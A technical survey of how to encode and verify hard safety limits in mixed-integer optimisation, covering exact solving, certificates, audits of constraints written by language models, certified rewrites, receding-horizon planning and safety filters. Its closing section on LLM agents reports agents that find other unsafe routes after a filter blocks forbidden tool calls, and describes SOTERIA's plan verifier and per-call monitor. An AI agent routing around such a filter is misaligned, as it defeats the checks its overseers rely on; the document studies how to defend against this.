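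An encoding is correct if every plan it allows satisfies the rules and every plan that satisfies the rules is allowed by the encoding. A planner that checks each plan against the rules before using it doesn't need to prove the first condition, since a forbidden plan fails the check. The check doesn't help with the second condition, because a plan that the encoding wrongly excludes never reaches the checker. A search for the worst legal flow depends on the second condition and on the solver having covered every case.

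Testing plans one by one can't replace such a search, because forty gates have more than a trillion on/off combinations, and each combination can allow infinitely many flows. A proof can cover many cases at once, but Wang and Abdulaziz note that for most kinds of planning problem, a certificate proving that no plan exists, or that a plan is optimal, can be exponentially long in the size of the problem. This worst case is unavoidable unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

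### Solving without tolerances

Since version 10.0, SCIP can solve mixed-integer linear programs without any tolerances (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). The new mode stores every number in the problem as a fraction, so 0.1 is exactly one tenth. The user has to turn the mode on before loading the problem, because rounding can first occur when SCIP reads the numbers.

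In this mode, SCIP does not treat a gate at 0.000004 as zero. If every gate is within the usual tolerance of a whole number but at least one isn't exactly whole, it still branches. With x ≤ 10⁷·y, it would therefore find the authorised plan with a profit of 20. A large M can still slow the search.

Calculating everything with fractions would take too long, so SCIP combines them with floating-point arithmetic, rounding each floating-point result in the direction that keeps the conclusion valid. An approximate dual price, for example, can still prove an exact bound. Suppose the fast calculation returns a dual price of 3.001 for the constraint x ≤ 40y, when the correct price is 3. In any legal plan, 40y − x is at least zero, so adding 3.001 times that amount to the profit can't reduce it:

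3x − 100y ≤ 3x − 100y + 3.001(40y − x) = 20.04y − 0.001x ≤ 20.04

The true maximum is 20, so the bound is slightly loose but valid. The last step relies on y ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0. If a variable has no finite bound, the method may prove nothing, and the solver must then use slower exact calculations. On Hoen and Gleixner's ordinary problems, 2.85% of all decisions needed a full exact linear program, but the figure was 29.89% for problems with unbounded variables. Declaring a bound on every physical quantity therefore helps exact solving too.

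SCIP also automates the fourth remedy. Its fast search methods still use floating-point arithmetic, so their plans are rarely exactly feasible. The exact mode rounds the integer variables in a promising plan, holds them at those values and solves for the other variables with fractions.

Hojny and colleagues measured the cost on a standard set of benchmark problems, with three runs per problem and a limit of two hours. They compared the exact mode with ordinary SCIP and with a reduced version that lacks the features the exact mode doesn't yet support:

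| | Exact | Reduced | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 161 | 235 | 342 |
| Average time, runs that at least one version solved | 2,731 s | 1,059 s | 255 s |
| Average time, runs that all three solved | 798 s | 223 s | 118 s |

The exact mode was 10.8 times slower than ordinary SCIP on the first group of runs and 6.8 times slower on the second. It was only 2.6 and 3.6 times slower than the reduced version, so much of the slowdown comes from missing features, which later versions may add. The factor of 10.8 may be an underestimate, because the exact mode ran out of time on more than half of the runs in that group. The exact mode may be too slow for a planner that has to decide every few minutes, but it is probably fast enough for an engineer who runs a safety check once, before the site opens.

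### Certificates and their limits

Exact arithmetic doesn't rule out programming errors, and SCIP is too complex for anyone to prove the whole program correct. Instead, SCIP can write a certificate while it solves, containing the problem in exact numbers, the best plan and a list of steps that prove no plan is better. For the pump with x ≤ 10⁷·y, the proof needs only two cases.

If y ≤ 0, three times the constraint x ≤ 10⁷·y, plus 29,999,900 times y ≤ 0, gives 3x − 100y ≤ 0.

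If y ≥ 1, three times x ≤ 40, minus 100 times y ≥ 1, gives 3x − 100y ≤ 20.

A gate must fall into one of these cases, so the profit is never more than 20. Larger certificates also use weighted sums of inequalities and splits into cases, and they add a step that rounds limits on whole numbers. For example, if three gates add up to at most 2.6, they add up to at most 2.

A checker only has to repeat the arithmetic, whatever method SCIP used to choose the multipliers, so it can be a much simpler program than the solver. SCIP comes with one checker written in C++. Another, more rigorous checker has a formal proof of correctness in the proof assistant HOL4.

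The certificate doesn't cover presolve, because SCIP's proof starts from the simplified problem that presolve produces. In the exact mode, presolve also calculates with fractions, but it could still contain errors. A separate part of the certificate lets the checker confirm that the final plan satisfies the original constraints, so the checker would catch a forbidden plan even if presolve had made an error. But if presolve wrongly removed some legal plans, the proof that no better plan exists would still pass, and a safety check could miss a danger. Another tool can certify presolve for problems that have only 0/1 variables and integer data, which excludes the pump because its flow is continuous.

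A certificate also does not show that the encoding matches the site's rules. If the maintenance constraint has the mistaken M of 20, SCIP could produce a certificate that no flow exceeds 25, and every checker would accept it, even though the rules permit 40.

*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (Looney, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows that certificates can become large. It concerns Chvátal's conjecture, an open question in mathematics about collections of sets that include every subset of their members. The conjecture states that, in such a collection, no group of sets in which every two overlap is larger than the largest group whose sets all share one element. Looney and colleagues proved this for sets drawn from eight elements, using SCIP's exact mode to search for a counterexample and certify that none exists.

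Earlier researchers had solved the same case in a single run without recording a certificate. They estimated that the certificate would exceed a terabyte, too large for the checker. Looney and colleagues split the problem into 38 subproblems and recorded a certificate for each. The certificates totalled 14 gigabytes, and checking them took 1,970 seconds of processor time. Recording them roughly doubled the total computing time for solving, from about 5 hours to about 11½.

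The certificates don't cover the split. Looney and colleagues proved on paper that their method of splitting loses no cases, and they checked that the 38 subproblems together make up the original problem. An engineer who divided a safety check into cases, for example one for each combination of operating modes, would need the same kind of argument that no case was missing.

### Joining a verified encoding to an unverified solver

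To cover the encoding as well, researchers can prove the program that writes it correct. Wang and Abdulaziz use a design in three parts, which Abdulaziz and Kurz introduced for another kind of planning in 2023:

1. An encoder translates the planning problem into a form that an existing solver accepts. Its authors prove, with a proof assistant, that the translation is faithful.
2. An ordinary, unverified solver finds the answer and writes a certificate.
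3. A checker with its own correctness proof accepts or rejects the certificate.

Nobody has to trust the solver, which is the most complex part and changes most often. If a bug in the solver produces a wrong answer, the certificate fails the check. The solver's developers can keep making it faster without affecting the proofs.

Wang and Abdulaziz apply the design to temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap. Their encoder turns each problem into a network of timed automata (simple machines with states and clocks). They prove that if a problem has a valid plan in which no action overlaps with itself, the network can reach a particular goal state. So if the checker confirms that the network can't reach that state, no such plan exists.

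This theorem guarantees only that every valid plan without such overlaps fits the encoding, which is what a claim of impossibility requires. The network may still be able to reach its goal when no real plan exists, but checking each plan before running it would catch that.

The proof took about 18,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. About 7,200 of those lines define what counts as a valid temporal plan, and only about 800 define the encoder. The definition of a valid plan has to specify, for example, what happens when two robots start to pick up the same block at the same moment. Wang and Abdulaziz wrote a simpler definition than the one in an existing verified plan checker, but haven't yet proved that the two agree.

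Their system can't yet certify a problem from start to finish. They have yet to turn the proved translation into a program that runs with the checker, or to verify the step that expands general actions, such as "a robot opens a door", into one action for each combination of robot and door. Their planning problems contain only true/false facts and durations, with no quantities such as a flow or a tank level. A verified encoder for the pump would also need a proof that every big-M constant it writes is a valid bound.

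## Auditing an encoding, including one written by a language model

A solver's certificate can't show that the constraints match the site's rules, so an engineer without a verified encoder has to check this with an audit, which compares the answers the constraints give with answers worked out from the rules. The procedure is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the constraints.

The pump model for this audit combines several earlier constraints:

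maximise 3x − 100y
subject to x ≤ 40y
x ≤ 5 + 95(1 − m)
P ≤ 5.9 + 4.1m
x ≤ demand
0 ≤ x ≤ 100, y and m = 0 or 1

The flow x needs authorisation (y = 1) and may never exceed 40. In maintenance mode (m = 1), which applies whenever the filter pressure P reaches 6 bar, x may not exceed 5. The site measures P before planning, so P is a constant here.

### Maximising the limited quantity

The engineer first replaces the profit with the flow x and asks the solver for the maximum. Demand must be at least 100 for this test, because a demand of 35 would hold the flow at 35 whatever the other constraints allowed. The engineer then repeats the test with different settings:

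| Setting | Highest flow under the rules | Wrong answer and likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure 3 bar | 40 | 100: the cap is missing. 25: the maintenance constant is 20 |
| Pressure 3 bar, authorisation denied (y = 0) | 0 | 40: no constraint ties the flow to y |
| Pressure 3 bar, maintenance on (m = 1) | 5 | 40: the maintenance constraint is missing or reversed |
| Pressure 7 bar, m left to the solver | 5 | 40: nothing forces m to be 1 |

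An engineer who fixes only the pressure would miss a reversed gate. Li and colleagues illustrate this error with an overtime rule, under which working hours h may exceed the regular limit H only if overtime mode is on (y = 1). The correct constraint is h ≤ H + My. If My is replaced by M(1 − y), the model allows extra hours only when overtime is off. The same mistake in the pump model gives x ≤ 5 + 95m. The solver can then set m = 1 and reach a flow of 40, which looks correct until the engineer fixes m at 1 and still gets 40.

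Fixing y at exactly 0 hides a different fault. If the authorisation rule is x ≤ 10⁷·y, a y of exactly 0 stops the flow, but the planner's solver may accept a y of 0.000001 as close enough to 0, which permits a flow of 10. The engineer can test for this by requiring a flow of 10 and minimising y with the planner's own solver settings. The answer should be 1. An answer of 0.000001 means that the solver's tolerance allows flow without authorisation. An answer of 0.25 means that the modeller declared y as a continuous variable, so the planner can use a quarter of an authorisation.

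The maximum can also be right by accident. Suppose the cap is missing but the maintenance constant is 35 instead of 95. When m = 0, the maintenance constraint limits the flow to 40, so the test passes. The missing cap shows up only if someone later changes the constant to 95, which is also valid.

If the solver stops early on a large model, the engineer should compare the limit with the solver's proven upper bound, not the best plan found so far.

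### Testing known plans

The next step is to test whole plans against the model. Legal plans should be feasible and forbidden plans infeasible. The engineer fixes the actions and the measured facts, such as a forbidden flow of 40 at 7 bar, and lets the solver choose the gate values. If any gate values make this plan feasible, the planner can find them too.

The most informative legal plans are at the limits of the rules, because a constant that is too small excludes those first. With a maintenance constant of 20, the model accepts an authorised flow of 20 but rejects one of 40. Plans from the site's logs are often too moderate to reveal this error. In the tank example, the highest logged level was 95, so every logged plan would pass with a constant of 15, although legal levels reach 110. It is better to construct plans from the rules, setting each gate to each position and the quantity it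 controls to its limit.

If the model rejects a legal plan, the engineer can also fix the gates at their proper values and substitute all the numbers into the constraints to see which constraint fails.

The forbidden plans used as tests should include one just above each limit, such as a flow of 41 when the maximum is 40, and one inside any forbidden range. If the pump vibrates at flows between 5 and 20, a flow of 12 should be infeasible. Maximising the flow would not reveal a missing vibration rule, because the result would be 40 with or without it.

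These tests each cover only one plan, so they can miss a fault that requires an unusual combination of gates. Maximising a quantity covers every combination at once, but only for that quantity.

### Tracing gates, constants and rules

The engineer also has to read the model and pick out the gates that represent facts. The engineer should be able to name the constraint that sets each one. For m, that constraint is P ≤ 5.9 + 4.1m.

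For each constant, the engineer looks up the recorded bound, recalculates it and checks whether any assumption has changed. The 95 is the pump's capacity of 100 minus the limit of 5, and the 4.1 is the highest possible pressure, 10, minus 5.9. If a constant has no record, someone has to derive it again before the site relies on it. The arithmetic can look correct even when a recorded assumption is wrong, such as an outdated pump capacity.

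Tracing the constraints in the model can't reveal a missing one, because there is nothing to trace. The engineer therefore also starts from the site's written rules and looks for the constraint that enforces each one. That would expose the missing cap that the constant of 35 concealed.

An audit can still miss rules that nobody wrote down. Li and colleagues describe an airline schedule that assigns a crew to every flight but may strand a crew away from its base. The modeller had included every stated requirement, but not the usual rule that crews start and finish at their base.

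All the tests except the reading are solver runs, so the site can store them with their expected answers and rerun them whenever someone changes the model.

### Why the right profit proves little

A common shortcut is to solve the model once and compare the profit with a known correct value, but this can miss an omitted limit. Suppose demand is 35 litres. In the correct model, the optimal plan is to buy the authorisation and sell 35 litres, for a profit of 105 − 100 = 5. A model without the cap of 40 gives the same plan and profit, because demand already limits the flow to 35 litres.

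The next table gives the profit at 3 bar for the correct model and for three models with one fault each:

| Demand | Correct model | Cap missing | Maintenance constant of 30 | Gate y declared continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 35 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 5 | 20 |

No single demand exposes all three faults. A demand of 60 doesn't reveal the continuous gate, because the optimal plan uses a whole authorisation anyway. Demands of 20 and 35 don't reveal the missing cap or the small constant. An unexpected profit means that the model or the expected value is wrong, but a correct profit doesn't rule out faults that leave the best value unchanged for those data.

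Comparing profits at several demands helps if the data include extremes, but someone has to work out the correct profit for each demand. The highest legal flow is usually easier to work out, because the rule often states it directly.

### How often language models get the encoding wrong

Benchmarks for language models that write optimisation models usually rely on this comparison of values. To find out how much it misses, Li and colleagues had thirteen language models each write a formulation and solver code for 484 problems with expert-validated reference models. Experts in operations research then compared each of the 6,292 answers with its reference.

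They found errors in 2,084 answers, about a third. Of the 4,788 answers that had the right optimal value, 580 still contained an error, or about one in eight. The rate varied widely between models:

| Language model | Right optimal value | Fully correct | Errors among answers with the right value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
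| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32b | 70.9% | 53.5% | 24.5% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |

Comparing values can also rank models wrongly. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained specifically for this task, ranked first of the thirteen by that measure but seventh by the share of fully correct answers.

The most common errors were in variables, such as allowing a fractional number of trucks, which affected 1,126 answers. Experts found constraint errors in 571 answers and objective errors in 92. In 675 answers the code did not match the model's own formulation, although 397 of those came from one small model, Qwen3-4b. An engineer who reads only the formulation would miss such an error, so the audit has to check the code that builds the solver's problem.

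Li and colleagues also sorted the possible errors into 83 types. Three concern big-M constants: the gate is reversed, the constant is too large or too small, or the code contains a bad constant although the formulation is sound. Another type is turning a hard constraint into a preference.

The experts labelled the 6,292 answers only by broad category, so the study doesn't show how often language models get a big-M constant wrong. It also left out some stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, because they would have made too few errors on these problems to study, so the 31.1% figure can't be taken as an estimate for the best current models. Li and colleagues say that those models can still fail on harder problems, and that benchmark problems may not represent specialised industrial ones.

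A smaller check found far fewer hidden errors. *AlphaOPT* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects lessons from a language model's failed attempts at optimisation problems. The model, GPT-4o, revises its program until it reaches the known optimal value, and the system then stores a lesson about what went wrong. Because this method treats a matching value as proof of a correct program, Kong and colleagues compared the programs with reference solutions. They found only three false matches (0.8%), all minor errors in a variable's type that did not affect the numerical results.

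That rate is close to MiniMax-M2.5's 1.0%, so the two studies are consistent. But a mistake in a variable's type can be harmless for one set of data and serious for another, as the continuous gate in the pump model shows.

### Advice about constants, and its misuse

The lessons that AlphaOPT collected include calculating the constant M from realistic bounds and giving each variable explicit upper and lower bounds. With the whole library of lessons, GPT-4o reached the correct optimal value on 56.0% of the problems in the LogiOR benchmark, compared with 46.7% with a standard prompt. On the OptiBench benchmark, the share rose from 72.7% to 93.5%. AlphaOPT hadn't learned from either benchmark.

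However, the advice on using big-M constants to link a quantity to an on/off decision often did harm. Among the problems that the model had not solved both with and without the library, Kong and colleagues found that this advice introduced a new error in 70% of the cases in which the system retrieved it. The model applied the pattern to problems without any on/off condition, which added unnecessary constraints and excluded legitimate solutions. The advice to declare explicit bounds sometimes led the model to invent upper limits.

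An invented bound has the same effect as a constant that is too small, so the engineer should give the language model the physical bounds with their sources, then check the encoding for any bound that isn't on that list.

### Automated detectors

Li and colleagues built a detector, also called OptArgus, to find such errors automatically. A coordinating language model reads the problem description, the formulation and the code, and passes them to up to four specialist models. These look for errors in the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. A fixed procedure then removes duplicate findings and ranks the rest. For comparison, Li and colleagues also gave the whole task to a single language model in one call:

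| Test | Single model | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with no false alarm (484 cases) | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted error, exact type ranked first (1,266 cases) | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Planted error, right broad category ranked first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Finding faulty answers among the 6,292 (F1 score) | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of faulty answers that the detector finds, and a perfect detector scores 1. OptArgus scored 0.617, so it misses many faulty answers, raises many false alarms, or both. Li and colleagues therefore recommend it as an aid to auditing, not as a certificate of correctness.

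A detector like this can help auditors decide which constraints to examine first, but the absence of a warning isn't evidence that a limit holds. A solver run that proves a maximum of 40 does provide that evidence for the model and data in that run, barring solver errors.

Someone who works directly from the site's rules should write the expected answer for each test. If the language model that wrote the constraints also writes the tests, it can repeat a misreading in both. For example, a model that misreads "exactly two pumps" as "at most two" may well write a test that counts a plan with no pumps as feasible, and the faulty encoding will pass it.

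### Certifying a rewritten model

Language models also rewrite existing optimisation models, for example to make them faster to solve. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks whether such a rewrite preserves the original problem. The program compares the original and rewritten models directly, so nobody has to trust the language model or its explanation.

RPX accepts a rewrite only if any plan that either model allows can be turned into a plan that the other allows, without making the objective value worse. The two models then have the same optimal value, and if one has no solution, neither does the other.

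The two models don't have to allow the same solutions. In Bai and colleagues' example, a quantity q of 0, 1 or 2 units passes through two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit delivered earns 2. The original model has a gate for each link:

minimise a + 2b − 2q
subject to q ≤ 2a, q ≤ 2b

The rewrite uses a single gate z for both:

minimise 3z − 2q
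subject to q ≤ 2z

To convert a solution of the rewrite into one of the original, set a = b = z, which leaves the cost unchanged. In the other direction, set z = 0 if q = 0 and z = 1 otherwise. If q is at least 1, then 2a ≥ 1, so a must be 1 because it is a whole number. The same holds for b, and opening the links costs 3 in both models. If q = 0, the conversion closes any open links, which can only reduce the cost. The rewrite has no counterpart for a plan that opens only the second link and sends nothing, but such a plan is never the best.

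A certificate contains these conversion formulas and a proof that they work for every feasible solution. RPX uses the two models to derive the list of conditions that must be proved, so the certificate's author can't leave one out. It calculates with exact fractions. According to Bai and colleagues, an earlier system called EquivaMap converts and tests only one computed optimum, so it leaves the other solutions unchecked.

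For the pump with full demand, RPX could certify a rewrite that replaces x ≤ 100y and x ≤ 40 with x ≤ 40y. No valid certificate could exist for a rewrite that drops the cap, because its best plan earns 200 and no original plan earns as much. Nor could one exist for a rewrite with a maintenance constant of 20, because an original plan earns 20 and no plan in the rewrite would earn as much.

Bai and colleagues tested RPX on 240 standard benchmark problems, each rewritten by an AI agent, and it certified every rewrite. The median check took 0.312 seconds and the longest 57.8 seconds, not counting the time to produce the certificate or read the models from text. In one case the agent had reduced the number of non-zero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331, and RPX checked the rewrite in 10.1 seconds. RPX also rejected all 12,544 certificates the researchers had deliberately made invalid.

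These results show that the checker can handle large models and many kinds of rewriting. They don't measure how often an agent's rewrite is correct, because the researchers prepared the certificates after choosing the rewrites. The checker has only 3,893 lines of code, but nobody has formally verified it.

The guarantee also applies only to the numbers in the two models. If demand is 35, a rewrite without the cap of 40 allows the same plans as the original, so RPX can correctly certify it. If the site keeps that rewrite and demand rises to 60, the planner exceeds the cap. The site therefore needs a new certificate whenever the data change. Bai and colleagues mention another system, FLARE, which proves rewrites correct for a general formula instead of one set of numbers, but someone must separately show that the numerical model matches the formula.

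The guarantee also depends on the objective. For the pump, a rewrite that allows only the best plan, y = 1 and x = 40, meets the criterion because no other plan earns more. A planner could use this rewrite, but an engineer using it to check whether the supply could ever stop would wrongly conclude that it couldn't. For a safety check, RPX must compare the two models with the quantity under investigation as the objective in both.

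A solution to the rewrite may also break the original rules until someone converts it back. Some of the agents' rewrites allow fractional values where the original requires 0 or 1, and the certificate proves only that a whole-number solution at least as good exists. The site must carry out the converted plan, but RPX doesn't yet include a general tool to convert solutions.

RPX also cannot show that the original model matches the site's rules. If the original contains the mistaken maintenance constant of 20, its best plan keeps the pump off and earns zero profit, and a faithful rewrite does the same. If an agent corrected the constant to 95, RPX would have to reject the rewrite, because the corrected model can earn a profit of 20 and no plan in the original can. The engineer therefore has to audit the original model before using it as the standard for rewrites.

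## Keeping the limit in force while the plan is carried out

A planner can solve its problem again with new measurements at every step. *Bridging RL and MPC for mixed-integer optimal control* (Wüthrich, Damle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme, which control engineers call model predictive control. The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead but carries out only the first action before it solves again. Every solution obeys the limit, but this doesn't guarantee that the next problem has a solution.

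### A legal action that leaves no legal action

Suppose the site has a small tank whose level must never exceed 80 litres. Rain adds 5 litres an hour, and nobody can stop it. A drain can remove up to 10 litres an hour, but it takes an hour to open. The pump can add up to 40 litres an hour.

A planner that looks one hour ahead starts at a level of 33. It runs the pump at 40, and the level rises to 33 + 40 + 5 = 78, which is legal. In the next hour, the rain takes the level to 83 even with the pump off, and an order to open the drain comes too late. No action is legal, so the solver returns "infeasible", even though the ceiling constraint was correct throughout.

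A planner that looked two hours ahead would avoid this. But if the drain took six hours to open, two hours wouldn't be enough either.

*Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees* (Schouwenaars, How and Feron, 2004) shows the same failure with a simulated aircraft. The aircraft can't fly slower than 2 metres a second or turn faster than 30 degrees a second, and it detects obstacles only within 30 metres. Every second, a MILP plans the next six seconds. Each obstacle has four gates, like those around the robot's rectangle. The planner steered the aircraft into a dead end too narrow to turn round in. After 17 seconds the MILP became infeasible, and the aircraft crashed.

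### Ending every plan in a safe state

Schouwenaars and colleagues prevent this with a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in what they call a basis state, where the vehicle can stay indefinitely without breaking any limit. For a helicopter, this can be a hover. An airplane can't stop in the air, so its plan must end in an obstacle-free circle to the left or right. A gate selects the side, and the model checks eight points on the circle.

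For the tank, a basis state is an open drain and a level of at most 80. The terminal constraint separates levels that are merely legal from levels that are safe:

| Level | Drain | Can the site keep the level at or below 80? |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Closed | Yes, even if it waits an hour before ordering the drain to open |
| 75 | Closed | Yes, if it orders the drain to open now |
| 78 | Closed | No |
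| 78 | Open | Yes, indefinitely |

From a level of 33, the planner can still run the pump at 40 if it orders the drain to open in the same hour. Or it can run the pump at 37, let the level reach 75 and give that order an hour later.

After the first action, the rest of the old plan still leads to a basis state. Adding one more step in that basis state gives a full-length plan that satisfies every constraint, so the new problem has at least one solution. The same argument applies at every later step, which establishes the guarantee.

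With this constraint, the simulated aircraft avoided the dead end and reached its goal in 33 seconds. When Schouwenaars and colleagues widened the dead end enough for the aircraft to turn, it flew in and circled there without crashing, but didn't complete its mission.

The argument assumes that the first problem has a solution, that nothing disturbs the vehicle, and that the obstacles within its detection radius are fully known and don't move. For the tank, the 5 litres of rain must be an upper bound. If a storm can bring 8 litres, keeping the drain closed is safe only up to a level of 72.

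Gates can also make it impossible to keep within the limits. In the method of Wüthrich and colleagues, a learned policy makes the yes/no choices and an optimiser then sets the continuous quantities. Their proof assumes that the optimiser can keep within the limits whatever the policy has chosen. They warn that this assumption fails if a choice disables equipment needed to do so. For example, if the drain and two pumps share a power supply that can run only two devices at once, a policy that switches on both pumps also disables the drain.

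### When the solver returns no plan

A storm, a faulty sensor or an outdated constant can still make the problem infeasible. The solver can also run out of time before it finds a plan. The site's operators need to decide in advance what happens in either case.

A common fix is to add a slack variable s ≥ 0, which loosens the ceiling to L ≤ 80 + s, and to penalise each litre of s in the objective. At a level of 78 the problem then has a solution, with s = 3. But the planner can also use the slack in ordinary hours, so the limit is no longer hard. At a level of 50, for example, with a penalty of 1 per litre, the planner gets a better objective value by running the pump at 40 and overfilling the tank by 15 litres.

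Solving twice avoids this. The planner first minimises s, ignoring profit, then fixes s at that minimum and maximises profit. At a level of 50 the minimum is zero, so the ceiling holds. At 78 the minimum is 3, and the planner exceeds the ceiling by no more than it has to. However, nothing limits how large the minimum can be. If a faulty sensor reports a level of 120, the planner will accept 125.

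A ranked relaxation sets those limits beforehand. The site's engineers list which rules the planner may relax, in what order and how far. They might let it first suspend a contract for minimum supply, then allow a level of 85 for one hour, but never relax the maintenance limit. The planner works down the list until it finds a plan, and records which rule it relaxed.

Another response is to follow the rest of the previous plan. Schouwenaars and colleagues recommend this when the solver times out, and it works because every plan ends in a basis state. In their simulation, the solver finished almost every problem within its one-second step, and when it didn't, it had usually found a good plan by then. In earlier work, they computed a separate rescue path at each step and followed it whenever the main problem became infeasible.

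A stored plan can also remain usable when the new problem is infeasible. Schouwenaars and colleagues mention letting the vehicle brake harder in the final part of a plan than in normal operation. The next problem may then have no solution within the normal limits, but the vehicle can still carry out the stored braking.

Switching everything off is the simplest response, but it is safe only if the stopped site is in a basis state. The next table compares the responses for the tank at a level of 78 with the drain closed:

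| Response | What happens to the level | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Slack with a charge | Reaches at least 83 | The size of the charge |
| Rest of the previous plan | Stays within 80 if that plan ended in a basis state, but it would then have ordered the drain already | A terminal constraint in every earlier problem |
| Pump off, nothing else | Reaches 83, then 88, and keeps rising | A stopped state that the site can hold |
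| Ranked relaxation | Reaches 83, then falls to 78 once the drain is open | Prior approval of 85 for one hour |

Of the four, only the stored plan keeps the original limit, so it should come first. The ranked relaxation should handle cases the model doesn't cover.

### Filtering the actions of a learned policy

Some systems don't plan with constraints at all. A neural network trained by trial and error proposes an action, and a separate filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. If a₀ is the proposal and the limit is g·a ≤ b, the filter solves

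minimise ‖a − a₀‖²
subject to g·a ≤ b

With a single linear limit, the answer is a formula:

a = a₀ − max(0, (g·a₀ − b) / (g·g)) · g

Suppose two pumps share a pipe that can carry at most 60 litres an hour, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 60. The network proposes flows of 40 and 30, which together exceed the limit by 10. Here g = (1, 1) and g·g = 2, so the filter subtracts 5 from each flow and sends the pumps 35 and 25. The filter leaves a proposal within the limit unchanged.

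Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, placed such an optimisation after a network that moved a robot arm. They had first tried penalising collisions, but with a penalty of 20 the network never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with a penalty of 1,000 it stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used the formula with a g learned from logs of random actions, and reported no violations during training in their simulated tasks. They left some room before each boundary because a moving object can't stop instantly.

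Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one limit affects the answer at a time. If the first pump also has a limit of 32, their formula enforces only the limit that needs the larger adjustment and returns 32 and 30, so the pipe receives 62. Solving the full optimisation with both limits gives 32 and 28.

The formula also fails for on/off rules. The vibrating pump, for example, must run at a flow of 5 or below, or 20 or above. The nearest allowed flow to 12 is 5, but the nearest to 13 is 20, so a tiny change in the proposal can change the flow by 15. The filter needs a gate to choose between the two ranges, which makes it a small mixed-integer problem.

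Even when it is legal, the nearest action may not be good. If a litre earns 3 from the first pump and 1 from the second, cutting 5 litres from each pump loses 20, while cutting all 10 from the second loses only 10. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) also criticises minimising distance for ignoring the effect on long-term performance.

A filter that looks only one step ahead can lead the tank into the same trap as the short-sighted planner. At a level of 33, it would pass a proposed flow of 40, because the resulting value, 78, is legal. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a predictive filter that passes an action only if a feasible backup plan exists afterwards, and otherwise changes the action as little as possible. If this filter could change only the flow, it would reduce 40 to 37. The predictive filter's guarantee also needs a terminal constraint.

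A simpler version stores one fixed backup policy, such as "pump off, open the drain". It tests whether the site could safely follow the proposal for one step and then switch to the backup. If not, it applies the backup immediately, so the tank would get no flow instead of 37. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains why this can be too cautious. A car at a level crossing can't safely drive for one more second and then stop, because it would stop on the tracks, but it could safely drive across.

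Several recent filters soften the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a penalised slack variable to the optimisation. For a cap of 40 and a proposal of 60, its formula gives

x = 40 + 20σ² / (σ² + λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty and σ measures how much several learned estimates of safety disagree. With λ = 4, the filter sends a flow of 44 when σ = 1 and 50 when σ = 2. It therefore permits a larger excess when the estimates are less certain. A hard limit needs the opposite, a wider margin when less is known.

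*FAITH* (2026) trains a second network to imitate the projection, again with a penalty. This network is fast and returns an action even when no action is allowed, but its guarantee holds only up to learning errors. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) samples up to 200 candidate actions and picks the nearest one that passes a learned safety test. If none passes, it uses the average action of a policy trained for safety, which may also fail the test.

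### Checking the tool calls of a language model

Agents built on language models act by calling tools, for example to cancel a booking or write a file. A filter usually blocks a forbidden call rather than replacing it, because there is no "nearest" allowed call. Blocking alone may leave the agent stuck. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and cites one in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study.

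*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter with a plan that an automatic verifier checks before the agent acts. In its airline example, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it. The language model writes its plan as a diagram of steps and conditions. The verifier tries to prove that every tool call will have valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the airline's rules. If a proof fails, the model revises the plan, up to eight times.

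The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each tool call before it runs. It adds the proposed call to the list of calls made so far and tests whether the longer list would break a rule. If so, it blocks the call and gives the reason, and the agent can look in the plan for another way forward.

He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models. Conformance is the share of tasks without a single violation, and success also requires completing the task. The baselines were an agent without a filter and three existing filters:

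| Benchmark | Tasks | Best baseline conformance, any model | Soteria conformance, all models | Best baseline success, Claude Opus 4.6 | Soteria success, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 90.0% | 100% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 93.0% | 100% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal | 43 | 93.0% | 100% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The monitor accounts for the 100% conformance score. On the airline tasks, verifying plans without it raised conformance only from 74% to 80% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 54% to 56% with Gemini 3 Flash. The score is also partly a result of how it was measured, because He and colleagues checked conformance against the same specifications that the monitor enforces.

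The verified plan mainly helps agents finish their tasks. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for a retail exchange and then passed the customer to a human. The size of the benefit is less certain for weaker models. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three revisions per plan, the verified plan averaged 50.8% success, compared with 48.0% for the best existing filter, with overlapping confidence intervals.

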